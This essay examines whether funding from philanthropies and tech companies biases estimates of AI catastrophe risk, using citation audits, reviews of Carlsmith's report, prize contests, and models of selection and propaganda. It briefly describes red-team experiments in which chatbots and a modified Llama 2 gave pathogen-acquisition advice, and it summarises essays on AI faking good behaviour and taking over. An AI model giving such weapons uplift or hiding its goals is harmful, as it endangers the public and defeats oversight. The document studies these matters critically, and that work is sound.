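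Belief in a time of perils is convenient for anyone who raises money to reduce existential risk, but people can hold a convenient belief for good reasons. Donors may not do the calculation anyway, since "1 in 6" is alarming enough without it. Thorstad's objections, if correct, would show that the estimates are too high, but not that money made them so, because an honest researcher with no funding could make all the same mistakes.

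### An audit of citations on AI and bioterrorism

The most detailed attempt to trace philanthropic money into published claims is *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a citation audit by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. It examines *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on whether developers should release powerful AI models openly. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and the developer can't take it back. The paper recommended that developers keep a model closed if its risks outweigh its benefits, and listed help with biological weapons as one of the risks.

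1a3orn followed every citation they could find on that risk, looking for evidence on two points. The first was whether a model would tell people anything they could not easily find online or in a textbook. The second was whether people fail to make biological weapons because they lack knowledge or because they lack something else, such as access to materials or laboratory skill.

This literature relied mainly on two experiments, the second of which came out while 1a3orn was writing. In the first, three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave advice about obtaining them. In the second, people with some training in biology used Meta's open model Llama 2 and a modified version of it to try to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary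 steps but not all. Neither experiment had a group that used only a search engine, so neither could show whether the models helped more than a search engine would have.

1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic. The company reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that unprotected models could help an attacker work faster than with internet access alone. Anthropic thought the effect was small at the time but growing quickly. It did not publish the data behind this judgment.

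Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in this chain:

| Recipient | Part in the chain of citations | Grants, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the student experiment in its own overview of AI risks | At least $4 million |
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the student experiment | About $1.4 million |
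| Helena | Think tank behind a cited statement on biosecurity | $500,000 |
| Author of a cited overview of AI and biological misuse | Described the risks as still largely speculative | $77,000 |

1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and mistakenly paid for experiments that could not answer the question. Or it may have wanted respectable research to cite in support of a ban it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the real explanation could lie between these two, but doubted that the research was effectively aimed at finding the truth.

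The criticism of the experiments held up well. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk. An author of the second experiment accepted some of the criticisms, and a co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of the cited literature valid.

The suspicion about the funder held up less well. A researcher who had worked for 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could remember only one project that the funder had asked for, and it had nothing to do with biology. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where another researcher had argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. The first researcher thought the topic had simply caught the interest of people in AI safety. The SecureBio employee said the evidence was thin because biosecurity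 researchers often believe that publishing their best evidence would help attackers. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed based on secret information have to be beyond reproach in everything they do show.

Commenters also objected that the policy paper was about future models and explicitly said that existing ones might not be too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to this distinction, but complained that the paper used claims about models that might be far off to justify steps to be taken soon.

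Like the experiments it criticises, the audit has no comparison group. It covers the biological citations in a single policy paper. Advocates of open models may cite equally weak studies, and so may policy researchers without Open Philanthropy money. Without knowing how often such papers rest on poor evidence, we can't say that the funding made this one worse.

One experiment counts against the claim that research on this topic could only ever give the alarming answer. According to *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum discussion from the same week, RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up the experiment, which compared teams using the internet with teams that also had a language model. RAND published its results in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the teams' plans. The result does not settle how dangerous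 later and much more capable models are, and experts interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* expect AI agents to start operating specialised biological tools on a user's behalf.

### Technology companies and the tobacco comparison

Critics who expect a downward bias start with companies, whose interests seem clearer. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tobacco, Big Tech, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2021) that large technology companies fund academics for the same reasons tobacco companies did: to look responsible, influence universities, shape the questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics they can use.

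Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies have an advantage that tobacco companies lacked. A social media platform records what its users do as part of its normal business, so the company is likely to notice harm before anyone else, and outside researchers need its permission to see the data. They compare this to a world in which only oil companies could measure how fossil fuels affect the climate. They also describe documents that Meta employees gave to the US Congress, alleging that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

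Their best example of a flattering design concerns statistical thresholds. Meta's researchers had counted benefits to users' well-being as real if the p-value was below 0.1, which is lenient. In later collaborations on the 2020 US election, which might have revealed harm, researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes. One of these studies found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers therefore did not count the effect as significant, though it would have met the threshold used for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the complaint is only that the researchers looking for benefits had used a more lenient standard.

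Selective funding can work without misconduct. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial distraction" for funding sound research that draws attention away from a product. Coca-Cola, for instance, paid for work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they support research on why users share false news instead of how platforms spread it.

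These arguments apply to AI in one important respect. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems control access to them and run many of the tests for dangerous abilities, so they could withhold a worrying result or publish only the tests their models passed. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw nearly all of their examples from social media, and they argue mainly from cases and precedents.

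### Counting ties to industry

Two recent studies measured how much research on social media and AI has ties to industry. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had recently received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees. They counted ties from the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rule, and verified every funding and employment tie by hand.

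*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It counted a paper as industry-funded only if its authors acknowledged company money. It also cites earlier work that found financial ties to big technology companies in 59% of the papers on AI ethics in top journals.

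| Research | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Social media articles in top journals (Bak-Coleman and colleagues) | Any author with recent funding, employment or collaboration | 49% |
| AI conference papers, 2018–2022 (Gnewuch and colleagues) | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |
| AI ethics papers in top journals (earlier work that Gnewuch and colleagues cite) | Any author with financial ties | 59% |

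Most of the spread probably comes from how the studies define industry involvement. The social media study counts a five-author paper as having a tie if one author wrote an article with a Microsoft researcher three years ago. The other study might not count a conference paper written entirely by Google staff if the paper doesn't acknowledge funding from Google. Gnewuch and colleagues also had to leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not include it. They found that industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year they covered.

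The social media study found that disclosure was poor. Only 20% of the articles mentioned an industry connection anywhere. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules would have required them to disclose. Ten percent of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Editors had ties more often than authors did (34% against 21%). Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one article in five had no link to industry among its authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named.

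To compare subject matter, the researchers also sorted the articles into five groups according to the sources they cited. Articles with industry ties were overrepresented in the group on how people share misinformation and scarce in the group on how platforms work. This is the pattern industrial distraction would produce, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies changed what scientists studied or chose scientists who already studied convenient subjects. They did not test whether articles with ties reached more favourable conclusions on the same subject. They also disclose minor ties of their own, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta and Microsoft funding for a centre where two of them work.

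Industry-backed papers attract more attention in both social media and AI research. Articles in social media research with industry ties had about twice the impact of others on average. Among AI papers, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that industry-funded papers tend to cite each other. Companies have better data, more computing power and well-known researchers, so this would probably happen even if their money biased nobody.

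All of these studies measure ties, topics and citations, and none collected estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. A researcher can co-write a paper with a Google employee without believing that AI is safe. The studies do show that companies pay many of the researchers who could assess the danger, and that readers could not reliably identify those researchers from the disclosures journals require.

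### Which estimate would an AI company want?

In 2023 the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This seems to conflict with the tobacco comparison, which assumes that AI companies, like cigarette makers, want people to think their products are safe.

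Some critics think the executives signed because high estimates are good for business. A machine that might end humanity must be extremely powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Fear can also lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. For example, the paper on the second bioterrorism experiment proposed making developers liable for catastrophes that their models cause and requiring them to buy insurance. A company with billions in revenue could pay the premiums more easily than a start-up or a university, and a commenter on the audit expected that some developers would keep their models closed to lower their premiums. There is a precedent in the tobacco industry, where Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, while its main rivals opposed it and called it a gift to the market leader. Talk of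 extinction might also work as industrial distraction by drawing attention away from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination.

On the other hand, alarm about AI hurts the companies that cause it. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a pause would have hit the leading companies hardest. A company that has publicly called its technology a threat to humanity will also find it harder to claim ignorance in court if something goes wrong. Fear can also drive staff away. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous AI researchers, left Google in 2023, citing his growing concern about the risks.

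The companies' history supports a third explanation, that some executives mean what they say. Campos and Schiff trace links between DeepMind's founders and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, back to DeepMind's founding in 2010. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he left to start Anthropic. Such people were worried before they had a company to promote, so the worry can't have started as marketing, though their stake could have affected it since. The statement they signed also committed them to nothing and contained no number, so it is weak evidence of their private estimates.

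Much of the disagreement goes away if we split a catastrophe estimate into two parts: the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance that the safeguards then fail. A company gains if people believe that the first is high, because that implies its technology will be good, and that the second is low, at least for its own systems. Suppose an unbiased expert would give 50% for the first and 10% for the second, or 5% overall. A company's expert might say 90% and 2%, or 1.8% overall. This expert sounds much more excited about AI but gives a lower estimate. The first part can at most double from 50%, while the second can shrink almost to nothing, so a company's interests probably lower the estimate for its own systems on net.

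A company can benefit from a high estimate of risk when the estimate covers its competitors' systems as well as its own. A company that sells access to closed models benefits from the belief that open ones are dangerous, since open models compete with its own. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest as well as a safety interest in its unpublished findings on biological weapons, though this doesn't make them wrong. Meta had the opposite commercial interest when it released Llama 2 openly. If commercial interests drive what companies say about risk, those that release open models should rate the danger of open models lower than those that don't. That pattern would not prove that commercial interests were the cause, however, because people who fear open models are unlikely to release one.

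## The view that funders choose people who already believe

The best defence of philanthropic funding against its critics is that researchers held their beliefs about catastrophic risk before they received the money. If so, any link between funding and risk estimates exists because funders choose researchers who already hold those beliefs, not because funding changes their estimates, and drug companies are the wrong comparison.

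The history of the field partly supports this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about catastrophic risk from AI by 2008, before Open Philanthropy existed. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, started out as a critic. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2012 piece of his as an example of the kind of critique the prize would reward, and a later series of his as an example of the best work on the other side. Karnofsky was giving out the money, so a grant can't have changed his mind. But both men are prominent, and a student who entered the field on a fellowship in 2022 probably formed detailed views after the money arrived. Nobody has checked how many researchers did the same.

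Philanthropic funders also have no product that a high estimate would help them sell. They have sometimes paid people to argue that the funders are wrong, and this is the best-documented part of the defence.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as part of the organization's "Worldview Investigations" project, though he presented the report's views as his own. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and got about 5%. A year later he raised this to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

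Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of them with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The reviewers gave their own probabilities of a catastrophe by 2070:

| Reviewer | Estimate | One of the reviewer's main points |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | above 77% | Society will respond incompetently, even to clear warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Dangerous AI will probably arrive by about 2030 |
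| Eli Lifland | 30% | The report gives too little weight to the problem of many actors |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | People might hand power to AI voluntarily |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | The report neglects biased decisions about deployment |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Serious failures are somewhat easier to avoid than the report assumes |
| David Wallace | 2% | We may need to understand an AI's goals to build it at all |
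| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early warnings will lead people to fix the problems |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Many competing actors can correct a misbehaving system |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Selecting for safe behaviour may be easy in practice |
| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | The report neglects the link with human misuse of AI |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | AI is very unlikely to disempower humanity permanently |

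The highest estimate was nearly four million times the lowest. Seven of the twelve reviewers were below Carlsmith's 5%, and the median was about 2.8%. The mean was about 17%, because three reviewers gave 30% or more. Garfinkel got his figure by multiplying his answers for the separate steps, and he was surprised by how small it was. He would have predicted a couple of percent.

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to get reviews and forecasts from 21 superforecasters. The equivalent for a drug company would be to commission hostile reviews of its own trial and let an employee put them online. Aschenbrenner's low estimate did not shut him out of the field either, as he was one of the five people who announced the Future Fund's prize in 2022.

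We can't infer from the reviews what experts in general believe, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. Few of the twelve were mainstream machine learning researchers, and an academic economist who also wrote a review declined to make it public. A funder can also tolerate a critic more easily for one review than for ten years of employment.

### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered large prizes to anyone whose analysis changed them. Strictly speaking, the probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund.

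| Proposition | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI ends humanity or drastically curtails its future, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

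The fund used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that would transform the economy as much as cheap software able to do any human job. It offered prizes on the first two propositions for arguments in either direction. The terms slightly favoured sceptics, because going from 15% to 3% cuts the odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 6, while going from 15% to 75% multiplies them by 17.

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow", and that they wanted to know quickly because the answer would affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions on AI would admit a mistake. To reassure entrants, the fund had Good Judgment select a panel of superforecasters, who could award $200,000 to an entrant whom the fund had wrongly passed over.

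FTX went bankrupt in November, so nobody found out whether the fund would have kept its promise. Beckstead and his team resigned, and he added a note saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. The offer still attracted some sceptical work. The essays listed on the Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page include Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and a piece by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI will change the world without taking it over.

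Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest that did award prizes. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely a catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were an anonymous panel of its own staff, including people from its global health team. Their estimates of the second probability ranged from about 5% to about 50% (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised points that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts.

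The contest received 135 submissions, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners:

| Prize | Winner | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
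| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance, by default, of faking good behaviour to hide other goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Past cases can supply starting probabilities for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Averaging over uncertainty in a different way gives a lower risk |

At least five of the six winning essays argue that advanced AI is less dangerous or further off than people worried about AI usually expect. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at around 1.6%, lower than any judge's estimate. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the $225,000 in prizes under potential risks from advanced AI, the same heading as the funder's other work on AI risk.

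Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. The funder had not paid for the tournament itself, but in December 2022, soon after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

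### What the prizes can't show

Schukraft explained that the judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. When readers asked how far the winning essays had changed the funder's views, they were told that the essays hadn't moved the judges very much. That isn't suspicious in itself, since the contest was meant to find challenges, and a panel whose estimates start at 5% will mostly be surprised by sceptics. But it means that a list of sceptical winners reflects the rules of the contest more than the beliefs of the people who give out grants.

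The sums are also small by the standards of the field. The contest and the separate award together cost $300,000, about a thousandth of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI by 2023. Wheaton's $37,500 prize might pay for some months of work, while someone with a fellowship or a post at an institute can write about the danger for years.

The $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence, because it supports people over several years. Open Philanthropy's staff also say it has funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk. But there is no published list of grantees with their risk estimates, so outsiders can't check whether these people are a large or small share of grantees.

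The reviews and prizes are fairly good evidence against the critics' cruder claim that funders want high estimates and punish anyone who gives a low one. They provide much less evidence about who gets hired.

### A hundred researchers

Suppose there are 100 researchers who have thought about some catastrophe. Sixty of them put its probability at 1%, thirty at 10% and ten at 50%. The mean is:

(60 × 1% + 30 × 10% + 10 × 50%) / 100 = 8.6%

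The median is 1%, since more than half of the researchers gave that answer. Now suppose a foundation funds everyone at 10% or above, and the other sixty go off to work on something else. The mean of the forty who remain is:

(30 × 10% + 10 × 50%) / 40 = 20%

The median of the forty is 10%. Although nobody has changed their mind, the mean has more than doubled and the median has risen tenfold.

The median can rise even if the sixty keep publishing. If they write one paper each and the funded researchers write *w* papers each, the median estimate across papers rises from 1% to 10% once 40 × *w* exceeds 60, or *w* exceeds 1.5. If the funded researchers write four papers each, the mean across all papers is about 15%. Selective hiring by companies can have the opposite effect. If an AI company hired only people whose estimates were 10% or lower, its ninety researchers would average 4%.

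The same skew can arise when the funder has no preference. Suppose it accepts everyone who applies, but only a tenth of the researchers who put the risk at 1% apply, compared with half of those at 10% and nine tenths of those at 50%. That gives 6, 15 and 9 applicants, whose estimates have a mean of 20.2% and a median of 10%. These figures are almost exactly those of the foundation that had a preference, so a survey of funded researchers can't distinguish a biased funder from a field that attracts worried people.

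The 20% estimate could still be right. Perhaps the sixty people who gave 1% had thought about the question for only ten minutes, and the foundation picked the people who understood it. We expect a cancer charity to fund researchers who think cancer is a serious problem. Selection misleads readers when it is unrelated to accuracy or favors less accurate forecasters, and nobody can score these forecasters to find out whether that happened. Either way, readers don't learn that sixty other people gave 1%.

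### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, asked what happens to a scientific community when a company funds the researchers whose methods suit it. They began with the real case of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, so many doctors assumed that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard was cautious and wanted to count deaths. Joel Morganroth measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks instead of years and made the drugs look good.

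Drug companies paid for the faster method. Morganroth held the same views before and after they funded him, but he published a great deal and chaired a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. Robert Winkle, also an early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the faster method. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. They may have killed tens of thousands of people or more.

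Holman and Bruner, who simulated this process, thought three conditions were enough to produce it: scientists who disagree about methods, a system that rewards productive scientists, and a company that can choose whom to fund.

1. Twenty scientists choose between two options. Option A (withholding the drug) succeeds 50% of the time, and option B (giving it) 45%, but the scientists don't know this. In each round they try the option they think is better, starting at between 50 and 100 trials each, and then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
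2. Each scientist has a method that makes an option look better or worse than it is. Scientist *i* sees B succeed at a rate drawn from a bell curve centred on 45% with variance σ². A scientist who counts a steadier heartbeat as a success might see 52%.
3. The company funds every scientist who sees B succeed at a rate more than *T* above its true rate, where *T* is 3 percentage points in the main simulations. Funding gives that scientist *F* extra trials in every round.
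4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, with a probability proportional to that scientist's number of trials.

Step 4 makes the effect last. If *F* is 100, a scientist who used to run 75 trials now runs 175, and is more than twice as likely to pass on a method as an unfunded colleague who still runs 75. The method that flatters the funder's product therefore spreads through the community even though the scientists are perfectly rational and ignore who pays them.

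The simulated community became less likely to settle on the better option when the company started funding scientists, and less likely still as *F* grew. When σ² was zero, so that all scientists used equivalent methods, the company had nobody to select and the effect vanished. Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported any scientist above a certain level of productivity. This made the outcome worse, because the company's money had helped the scientists it funded reach that level. The public funder improved the outcome only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

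Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance how often each scientist's method will give the answer it wants. In their version, which has 100 scientists, the company has to learn this by funding people and seeing what they find. It makes half of its choices at random so that it keeps exploring. The company still disrupted the consensus, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. A second funder that gave out money at random counteracted the company, though not completely.

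### Does the model fit catastrophe estimates?

Some of the selection view's assumptions fit research on catastrophic risk rather well. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely, and philanthropic money pays for training newcomers as well as for research. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's objection is also weaker here than in medicine, because a foundation can read an applicant's published estimate, while a company can't look up a scientist's future results.

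Other assumptions of the model don't fit estimates of catastrophic risk. The scientists in the model run thousands of trials and base their beliefs on the results. Nobody can run trials of human extinction, so a funded estimator can persuade colleagues only through arguments and reputation. The mistake about the heart drugs was also corrected by a large trial that counted deaths, which many industry-funded researchers helped to lead. It is hard to think of a similar trial that would correct a mistaken consensus about AI catastrophe, whether it overstated or understated the risk.

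The biggest difference between the model and the AI case is that Holman and Bruner know the right answer and give the company a stake in the wrong one. With AI, we don't know which estimates are too high. If a foundation happened to favour the more accurate researchers, the same process would presumably spread good methods. So the model shows that selection can move a field without corrupting anybody in it, but it doesn't show which way the field has moved.

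One possible remedy is to award grants by lottery. In the example above, a lottery for 40 grants would on average pick 24 researchers who estimate the risk at 1%, 12 at 10% and 4 at 50%, and their mean estimate is again 8.6%. Real proposals for lotteries first filter out weak applications, which brings back some of the funder's judgment. A lottery also can't help if the sceptics never apply.

### Selective sharing

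A sponsor can also publicise selected results without interfering with the scientists who produced them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, based on the tobacco industry, which sent doctors, journalists and politicians a pamphlet that stressed favourable research.

Their scientists also choose between two options, but here B is better. A succeeds 50% of the time and B slightly more often, say 55%. Policy makers run no trials and learn from some of the scientists. They start out leaning towards A, on average giving a 25% probability that B is better. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to them only the ones that favour A. These results are genuine, and the policy makers update on them by Bayes' rule, but they don't allow for the selection.

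Suppose a scientist tries B ten times. B will succeed four times or fewer, and so look worse than A, in about 26% of such studies. If all twenty scientists in a community test B, the propagandist has about five misleading studies to share in each round. The policy makers are weighing whether B works 55% or 45% of the time, so each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. A study with four successes and six failures therefore lowers a policy maker's confidence that B is better from 25% to about 18%, and five such studies would lower it to about 4%.

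Results that come straight from the scientists pull the other way. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war, in which a policy maker's average belief changes from one round to the next like this:

belief in the next round = *Y*<sub>P</sub> × *Y*<sub>S</sub> × belief now

The propagandist's pull, *Y*<sub>P</sub>, is always below 1, and the scientists' pull, *Y*<sub>S</sub>, is always above 1. If their product is below 1, the policy makers move towards the wrong answer while the scientists become more than 99% sure of the right one. A long scientific debate then moves the policy makers further from the truth, because it gives the propagandist more rounds.

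Policy makers are harder to fool when they listen to more scientists, when the gap between the two options is larger, and when studies are larger. A larger gap and larger studies both leave the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. In the example, the chance of a misleading result falls from 26% with ten trials to about 13% with a hundred and less than 0.1% with a thousand. Adding scientists doesn't help if each policy maker still listens to the same number of them, and it often hurts, because the propagandist then has more misleading studies to choose from.

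Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs honest studies but publishes only the convenient ones. With a fixed budget, the propagandist always did best by splitting the trials into the smallest possible studies. Someone who can afford 1,000 trials of B could run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the failures, about 450, and B would seem never to work.

This model fits some of the evidence behind catastrophe estimates better than it fits the estimates themselves. Researchers can repeat a test of whether an AI system deceives its users, and tests with few trials will sometimes give odd results. An AI company or advocacy group could therefore share only the convenient results without faking any.

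In the model, the average of the scientists' results approaches the truth as more of them report. There is no reason to expect the same of experts' estimates of extinction risk, because these are not experimental results, and the experts may all have read the same few books. Consulting more experts therefore gives a reader a better picture of expert opinion, but not necessarily of the risk.

People with no agenda can still misreport opinion. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who shares one result from each side in every round, which slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better option. Catastrophe estimates are easy to distort in the same way. A journalist who quotes one of the sixty researchers at 1% and one of the ten at 50% gives readers an average of 25.5%, which is further from the true mean of 8.6% than the foundation's selection was.

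## Whether scarce data leaves more room for a sponsor's influence

Catastrophe estimates seem easier to bias than drug trials, whether upward or downward. A company that wants a favorable trial result still depends on how real patients respond, whereas almost no data could contradict someone's preferred probability of catastrophe. But this doesn't show that anyone's estimate has actually shifted.

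The argument implies that if the same influence acts on two judgments by the same people, the one that depends less on measurement should shift more. Forensic psychology offers the best test of this prediction, because courts let opposing sides hire their own experts and often ask those experts how dangerous a person is.

### The same offenders, scored for two sides

About 20 American states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end if a court finds them likely to offend again. Experts at these hearings often use two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), scored out of 40, requires the assessor to judge, for example, whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R has ten items, mostly facts from the record, such as the offender's age and past offences. Assessors should disagree less often about these facts than about whether someone is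 charming.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether experts' scores depend on who hired them. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the two scoring instruments if they returned later to score case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people signed up and 108 returned. A lawyer talked to the returning experts for 15 minutes, telling half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.

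The lawyer's remarks were mild. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, reports that he said as defence lawyer that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". He said as prosecutor that the offenders his side brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow.

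The legal case was fictitious. All the experts scored files from the same three old cases, and some also scored a fourth, about a man with very low psychopathy. Four people guessed that the legal case was not real, and the researchers discarded their data. A National Science Foundation grant paid both groups at the same rate. Because the researchers assigned the experts to sides at random, differences in their earlier views could not explain a consistent gap between the sides.

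Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On the PCL-R the gap averaged about three points in each of the three main cases. The researchers expressed the gaps as Cohen's *d*, which compares a difference between two groups with the ordinary spread of scores:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. If prosecution experts average 26 points, defence experts average 23 and the standard deviation is 4, *d* is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The largest *d* in the experiment was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance effect.

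The gaps were smaller on the more factual instrument, the Static-99R. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives a range of 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R and 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R. Short says that none of the Static-99R gaps was statistically significant, while the blog post says that one of the four was. Either way, the same experts, with the same files and the same lawyer, showed larger gaps on the instrument that left more to their judgment. This is the best evidence that scarce measurement leaves more room for allegiance.

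### How often the experts clashed

Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court would. The prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs, which makes it look as if allegiance had made gaps that large ten times as common.

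That overstates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed a lot. In one case, prosecution experts gave the same man scores from about 12 to 35, and defence experts gave him scores from about 17 to 34. A three-point gap between the sides and a *d* of around 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much spread, about 16% of pairs would show a six-point gap in the prosecution's direction even without any allegiance effect. A three-point shift raises this to about 31%, close to the observed 29%. Allegiance therefore roughly doubled the number of large clashes, and the 3% figure is based on far more consistent scoring than these experts achieved.

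Scarce data makes experts disagree at random, which widens the range of estimates. It also makes them easier to pull in one direction, which moves the average. The enormous variation in estimates of AI catastrophe is evidence of the first effect but not of the second.

The experts' experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders did not predict which of them would lean towards their side, and the lean did not come from a few extreme people. The experts didn't recognise it in themselves. Those in the public sector thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older and younger experts blamed each other. So a researcher's sincere assurance that a grant hasn't affected their views is weak evidence that it hasn't.

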